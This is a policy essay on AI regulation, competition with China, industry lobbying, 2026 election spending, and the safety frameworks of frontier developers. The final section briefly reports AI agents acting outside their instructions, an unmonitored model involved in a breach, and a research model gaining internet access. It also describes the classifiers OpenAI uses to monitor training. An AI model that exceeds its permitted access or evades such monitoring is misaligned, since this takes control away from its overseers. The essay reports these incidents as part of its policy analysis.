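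McGuire gives the best reply to Alexander. He wants governments to write strict rules quickly. But he told Froman that while China is close behind, it would be "extremely difficult politically, and potentially unwise" to adopt rules that let China close much of the gap. He would first cut China off from American computing power, then use the larger lead to regulate. Otherwise, he warns, a president may have to choose between stopping AI systems from hacking companies and keeping the country's technological supremacy.

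This is a good argument for tighter chip controls, which Alexander also supports, but a weak one for postponing tests that add a few days of delay. It also leaves open how large a lead would be enough. Sacks's estimate of the lead rose by three months in a year, but he became no more willing to regulate. McGuire himself expects a very damaging cyberattack or accident involving AI within a year, so the harm may come before the lead is wide enough.

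### Whether American rules would slow China

So far C has been zero. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an argument that C is much larger. The analysis compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who has to slow down when the boat does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that Chinese developers depend on distillation because they have only about a tenth as much computing power as US developers.

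There is some evidence that Chinese AI developers depend on American technology. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American models. McGuire thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology. A rival that copies finished American models has to wait for them, so a 30-day review of those models would delay the rival by 30 days too.

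A speed limit would erode the American lead more slowly if China's progress depended partly on American models. Suppose half of China's progress comes from following those models and the other half is its own. If American developers go at half speed, Chinese developers go at three-quarters speed, and the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month. It then lasts 24 to 36 months instead of 12 to 18. If all of China's progress came from following, the lead would never disappear.

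Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying American models. McGuire notes that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and China's large contribution to published AI research suggests that its developers could make progress without American models to copy. They might also respond to an American slowdown by investing more in their own research.

Safety rules could also protect the lead from theft. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models, the numbers needed to run a copy. If a stricter security rule removed a one-in-ten chance that China would steal the best American model and wipe out a lead of seven and a half months, it would preserve about three weeks of that lead on average, several times the delay caused by testing. The real benefit would be smaller, because a thief would still need chips to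 use the model and SB 53 doesn't set a security standard. Alexander adds that tracking the location of chips, which safety advocates want for other reasons, would make smuggling harder.

China's own rules also slow its developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Later models generally cleared the process within weeks. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, but a delay affects the race whatever the reason for it.

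### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments are making a bad bargain by giving up oversight to gain speed and planning to deal with the dangers after they have won. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each country then uses the other's deregulation as an excuse for its own. American politicians point to China, while China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI in 2023, partly to support its industry. Both countries end up with less protection, and neither gets further ahead.

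Abiri disputes three assumptions behind forgoing regulation to stay ahead in AI. The first is that a lead lasts. He cites Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% to 1.70% in the 13 months to February 2025. The second is that regulation slows developers substantially. He reports that firms in a British scheme for testing new financial products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more money, and he credits California's emissions rules with helping to create Tesla. The third is that being first adds more to a country's security than the lack of rules takes away. He argues that unregulated AI would give enemies better tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

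His first point can support the opposite conclusion. As with companies, a shorter lead is worth less, but each month of delay takes away a larger share of it. The gap has also stopped shrinking on Stanford's measure, where it was 2.7% in March 2026.

The evidence on whether regulation slows innovation comes from rules quite unlike the ones Sacks opposes. Financial firms volunteered for the British scheme to get help bringing products to market. California's emissions rules created demand for electric cars, while a safety test for AI doesn't obviously create demand for any product. These cases refute the claim that regulation always slows innovation, but they can't show that a ten-month review of each new model would be harmless.

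Abiri's third point is his best because it holds even if regulation is burdensome. A country can finish first and still be less safe if its own developers release tools that help its enemies. But "the only way to win this game is not to play" is little help to a government whose rival keeps competing. That government would still have to decide which precautions are worth taking alone, and those in the table that impose little burden are the easiest to defend.

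### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union looks like a warning to anyone who wants to regulate AI. It has few leading developers, and after passing the first broad AI law, it postponed part of that law because it feared for its competitiveness.

The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In November the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in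 order to comply weren't ready. The rules now apply from December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The rules for developers of general-purpose models stayed in place. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models also have to test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

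Europe therefore delayed the rules that fall mainly on businesses using AI and their suppliers, and kept the rules aimed at frontier developers. By Alexander's reasoning, that is the right choice for a region worried about competition, although the companies had asked in their letter for a pause in both.

The law also does little to explain Europe's position. American developers were far ahead before any of its duties applied, and they have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. Europe's AI data centres will have about two gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had roughly 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's lag far more on its divided capital markets and barriers to moving for work than on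 its earlier digital laws.

Investors may still have avoided Europe because they expected strict rules, and there is no Europe without the act to compare it with. But Europe had no lead in AI to lose, so its experience is better evidence of how competition affects regulation than of whether regulation makes a country lose its lead. Fear of falling further behind helped to postpone the high-risk rules before anyone could measure their effects.

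## How companies turn expected gains into political influence

The heads of some 40 European companies asked for a pause in the AI Act and got part of what they asked for. Few of the about 450 million people in the market the act covers had enough at stake to organize a reply. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit can exceed the cost of the whole campaign, but in a large group no member's share is big enough, so the group stays unorganized unless it can reward people for joining, as a trade union does.

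Suppose a proposed rule would require every AI developer to run a four-week safety test, at a cost of about $50 million to Alder, an invented firm. Spending $5 million on lobbying against the rule would be worthwhile for Alder if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than ten percentage points. Suppose also that the test would spare the public $3.3 billion in expected harm, or $10 for each of 330 million people. The public would then have 66 times as much at stake as Alder, but a citizen who gave $10 to a campaign for the rule would break even only if that gift alone raised the rule's chance of passing from zero to 100 percent.

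Companies have even more reason to fight over whom a rule covers. If the law applied to Alder but exempted Birch, the same four weeks would cost Alder $800 million. Alder would benefit from spending $5 million to get Birch covered if that raised the chance of Birch being covered by two-thirds of a percentage point.

Olson's argument works best for issues that most people ignore. Voters can punish a politician without joining an organization, and a rich donor can pay for the public's side of a campaign. Companies in the same industry may also want different laws. All three happened in the American fight over AI.

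### Lobbying, advice and threats

American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, collected the figures for April to June 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
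| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

The specialist AI companies still spend less but are catching up. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. That total isn't comparable with the table, because the report's figures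 imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. The two groups may count payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

Lobbying costs very little compared with what the companies earn. The $1.97 million Anthropic spent on lobbying was a record for the company but equaled only about 22 minutes of its revenue. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

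The totals don't show what a company asked for. They cover everything it lobbied on, from AI to taxes, and they leave out lobbying in the states. Anthropic, which was spending more than OpenAI on lobbying, was asking for more regulation, though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

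Lobbyists also give technical advice and help to draft bills. A legislator who must define a dangerous model depends on people who have built one, most of whom work for the companies the law would cover. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping the questions that officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. This influence is hard to judge because the advice may be right. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as TIME revealed the following year. The final AI Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk, an approach that many independent experts would also defend.

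A company can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A company can't escape such a law by moving its offices, and giving up California's customers would cost more than complying with most safety rules. A threat to move jobs, tax revenue and data centres is more credible, because the company can still sell in the state after moving them.

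The argument about China serves a similar purpose in Washington. Industry groups argue that 50 different state laws would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). How true this is depends on the rule. Politically, the argument presents a rule that burdens a few companies as harmful to the country, so a legislator who would refuse the industry a favour can vote the same way in the name of national security. The industry isn't consistent about China, however. Nvidia had argued for selling advanced AI chips there. Its lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and the White House lifted its ban on those sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

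### What happened to three state bills

Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. In August 2024 legislators dropped plans for a new state regulator and removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and it let the attorney general seek penalties for poor precautions only after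 a model had caused harm or become an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, this is a reason for a broader law. But he had also said the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, and outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more to him.

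Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Technology trade groups opposed it, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed Europe's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as already complying with California's rules. Legislators removed a requirement that developers undergo outside audits starting in 2030. They also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead, if the state approves one. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

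New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had worked in technology, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it, and in December she agreed to sign it only after legislators promised amendments based largely on SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, though they still wanted a federal law.

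| Bill | Bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, as Newsom signed it | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
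| RAISE Act, with Hochul's amendments | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York both ended up requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, without a general ban on releasing a dangerous model. Publishing a plan hardly delays a company, but a ban on release could delay it by months, so the final laws left out the clauses that a company in a race would most want removed. Newsom's academic advisers also concentrated on disclosure, so lobbying isn't the only possible explanation. But New York's legislature had already voted for the stricter version when the companies lobbied the governor.

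### The attempts to override the states

The industry also sought preemption, a federal law or order that would override AI laws in every state at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and that set no federal safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the provision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt, and many state attorneys general and Republican governors also objected.

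Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the freeze with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that winter and failed again. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

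In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so companies still needed Congress to override them.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it offered the states' defenders mandatory audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan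 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The following month, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors also presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

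There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A company can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Small companies would also struggle to follow 50 different laws. But the state laws for frontier developers have so far differed little, because New York copied much of California's. A freeze on state laws without federal rules would have removed the only binding American safety laws aimed specifically at frontier developers.

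Congress has also been asking for more in return for preemption. The 2025 proposal offered no federal safety rules, while the 2026 draft offered twice-yearly audits in return for a shorter freeze on state laws. After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a tougher law early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Trump would still have to sign it. The industry might have got better terms by accepting something like the FRONTIER Act in 2025.

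### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI groups spent $72.3 million, according to a count of federal filings up to 6 November used in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and those that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

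The largest network on the first side is Leading the Future, which wants one national law to replace state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. By Gage's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million. The largest network on the other side is Public First. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs.

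A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions and tries to defeat industry-backed candidates. Unions are the kind of organization that Olson thought could speak for a large group. But most of the money for stricter rules came from one company and people connected with it, so the public's side was well funded partly because a competitor in the race chose to pay for it.

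Other counts give very different totals. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, including some that don't have to name their donors. In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The lowest figures cover only money spent for or against federal candidates, so they leave out general advertising, money saved for later and state races, for which Meta alone set aside $65 million.

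The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown other legislators that writing an AI law could bring heavy campaign spending against them, but it hadn't gotten an opponent of such laws elected.

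In November the network lost the three competitive races that Gage lists. The largest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham with $3.2 million according to federal records, or $4.8 million according to press reports. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democrats generally won and its Republicans mostly lost. One of the winners was Wiener, who wrote California's two bills and will represent San Francisco in Congress. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, succeeded in all 11 races where they tried to defeat a candidate, though both groups count the defeat of the same Ohio senator.

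### What the results say about voters

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that mainly attacked Republicans was likely to do well whatever its position on AI. Public First offers a rough comparison because it backed supporters of AI safety in both parties. If voters had chosen mainly on that issue, the Republicans it backed should have done about as well as the Democrats. Party seems to have mattered much more, although the candidates also differed in other ways.

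The networks' earlier successes are also weak evidence of influence. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, Bores's. A network can build a record like this by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency groups doing this to reward loyal politicians and improve their win rates.

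Many of the advertisements weren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters persuaded by these advertisements were not expressing a view on safety tests. Both networks even supported the same candidate for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds. WYSU (2026) reports that Leading the Future funded a group backing him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First praised his apparent opposition to preemption.

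The evidence that voters care about AI in general is stronger. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victory partly to anxiety about technology, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Trahan claims a mandate in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). But people who vote against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on whether auditors should inspect models such as Claude.

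Campaign money can influence legislators even if it sways few voters, as long as legislators fear it. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign-spending network, spent about $200 million around the 2024 elections, and the next year Congress passed a major bill that the industry wanted. In 2026 cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks legislators now have much less reason to fear these groups, and Hashim expects the same for Leading the Future. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.

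### OpenAI's position and its president's donations

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents. It also said it would support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation.

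OpenAI and Leading the Future both want a national law, so their positions overlap. Brockman gave his own money, and a company doesn't have to agree with its president's politics. But a "national framework" can be stricter than the state laws it replaces, or it can be almost empty. NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. A company can honestly support a strict federal law in public while its president's money helps elect people who would pass only a weak one.

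Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier welcome of the final RAISE Act, which he co-wrote. The network may have objected to his stricter original version or to his opposition to preemption. Either way, the $8 million spent against him would probably make a stronger impression on legislators deciding whether to write the next AI law than OpenAI's praise for the act.

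OpenAI could make its position clearer by naming the federal bill it supports and opposing any freeze on state laws until Congress passes it. Anthropic has come closer to this by giving money to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU.

### Regulatory capture from both directions

Regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, doesn't always weaken rules. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often welcome regulation because the state can keep out competitors in ways that companies can't. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They require evidence that a rule moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended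 this and helped cause it. Successful lobbying isn't enough evidence, because a company may lobby against a bad rule.

By that standard, the weakening of the state bills is suggestive but not conclusive. Companies asked for less demanding laws and got them, especially from governors. Whether the public lost out depends on how dangerous the models are and whether a ban on releasing them would have worked, and the two sides disagree on both. The industry also lost its biggest fight, in the Senate, by 98 votes. It has been more successful at influencing the details of laws, which few voters follow, than at preventing laws from passing.

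The opposite charge is that safety rules protect the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress share this suspicion, and quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

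Lewis is right that this can happen. The $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for a large company's safety tests would add only 0.1% to the cost of training a $25 billion model, but it would add 10% for a newcomer training a $250 million model.

The laws that Anthropic has supported mostly avoid this problem. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they cover Anthropic and its largest rivals but not most newcomers. The FRONTIER Act also varies its duties by size. A company that wanted to keep newcomers out would have little use for these exemptions. But the exemptions leave a gap, because a small company could build a dangerous model. Newsom raised this objection to SB 1047.

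Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large competitors. If Alder already tests its models for four weeks and Birch doesn't, a law that makes Birch wait too is worth about $750 million to Alder. Sacks might call that using the state to hurt a rival, but making both companies wait is also the purpose of a common rule. Alder's motive is the same either way, so evidence that Anthropic would profit from a rule doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

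The terms of a rule are more informative. Requiring companies to publish safety plans gives incumbents little power over competitors. Requiring government approval before release gives them more, because officials would probably rely on the leading developers to help write the tests, and a new company could run out of money while it waited. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models therefore deserves more suspicion on this point than its support for SB 53. Independent testers, a fixed deadline for decisions and an exemption for less capable models would make such a system less likely to protect the leading companies.

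## When developers accept limits on themselves

A company that already tests its models gains when a law requires its rivals to test theirs, so its support for the law doesn't show how much it would give up for safety. The limits it accepts when no law requires them are better evidence of that.

Alder could show unilateral restraint by testing every new model for four weeks whatever Birch does, which would cost it $800 million per model if Birch didn't wait. It could instead make a conditional commitment to test once it has proof that Birch is testing too. This would cost about $50 million if Birch agrees and nothing if Birch refuses. Both companies could also ask the government for a common rule, but neither would have to do anything until the government acts.

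In practice, developers' promises often mix unilateral and conditional restraint. Several developers have published safety policies that look unilateral but contain a clause that lets the company take fewer precautions if its rivals do.

### The exit clause in OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

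A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

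OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a cyberattack. If only one developer, Alder, has a capable enough model, its safeguards might stop 90 of them. If a second developer, Birch, then sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of the 90 will go to Birch. Alder's precautions now prevent very little harm but cost as much as before.

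The argument works for a single decision but is less reassuring when rivals use it to respond to each other. Suppose an inspector scores Alder's safeguards at 90 out of 100 and Birch's at 40. Alder can cut its score to 41 and still be more protective. If Birch then drops to 20, Alder can drop to 21. The duty to be more protective than a rival sets no minimum. The condition about overall risk could set one, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it.

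A careless rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create.

The clause letting OpenAI lower its safety standard in response to a rival's behaviour drew criticism when it was published, Fortune (2025) reported, but it remained in the company's Preparedness Framework well into 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite because the document, mostly written in 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which summarizes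 the clause. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework that would require structured evidence of safety before a frontier training run could continue. It remains unclear whether a rival's behaviour will still be a reason to lower the standard.

Google DeepMind kept a similar freedom in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, reasoning that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause because it could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

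### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. An Anthropic executive told TIME that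 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change in a post. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. By the time a longer laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. The federal government had also done little about safety, and one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

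That last reason is hard to dispute, since a promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone. The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is weaker. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduces the risk, though by much less than a common limit would. Anthropic's conclusion holds only if a company slightly behind the frontier loses most of its ability to do useful safety research or influence its rivals.

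The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The third applies regardless of how capable the models are.

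| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has done so |
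| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has a large enough lead or when all its competitors are being careful. One careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

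In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. The company said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same. This resembles a conditional commitment, but "expect" is weaker than "will", and Anthropic didn't specify how much it would slow down. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

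### Pauses that no law required

Developers have sometimes done more than these policies would suggest. OpenAI paused its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident raised concern about AI agents acting outside their instructions.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and had put its largest frontier training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then required monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Automated classifiers now check every token a model processes and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious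 activity.

This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work needs, ten times Scott Alexander's estimate of 2% for testing, audits and chip tracking. By Alexander's conversion of computing power into time, a 20% increase across all of a company's work would shorten its lead by one to two months. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way, but a competitor that skipped the monitoring would still save a lot of money.

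The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

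These pauses show that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. But both were short and followed failures in OpenAI's own security. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention, so OpenAI had self-interested reasons to stop even if it ignored the danger to others. Competition most affects precautions against harm that would fall mainly on outsiders.

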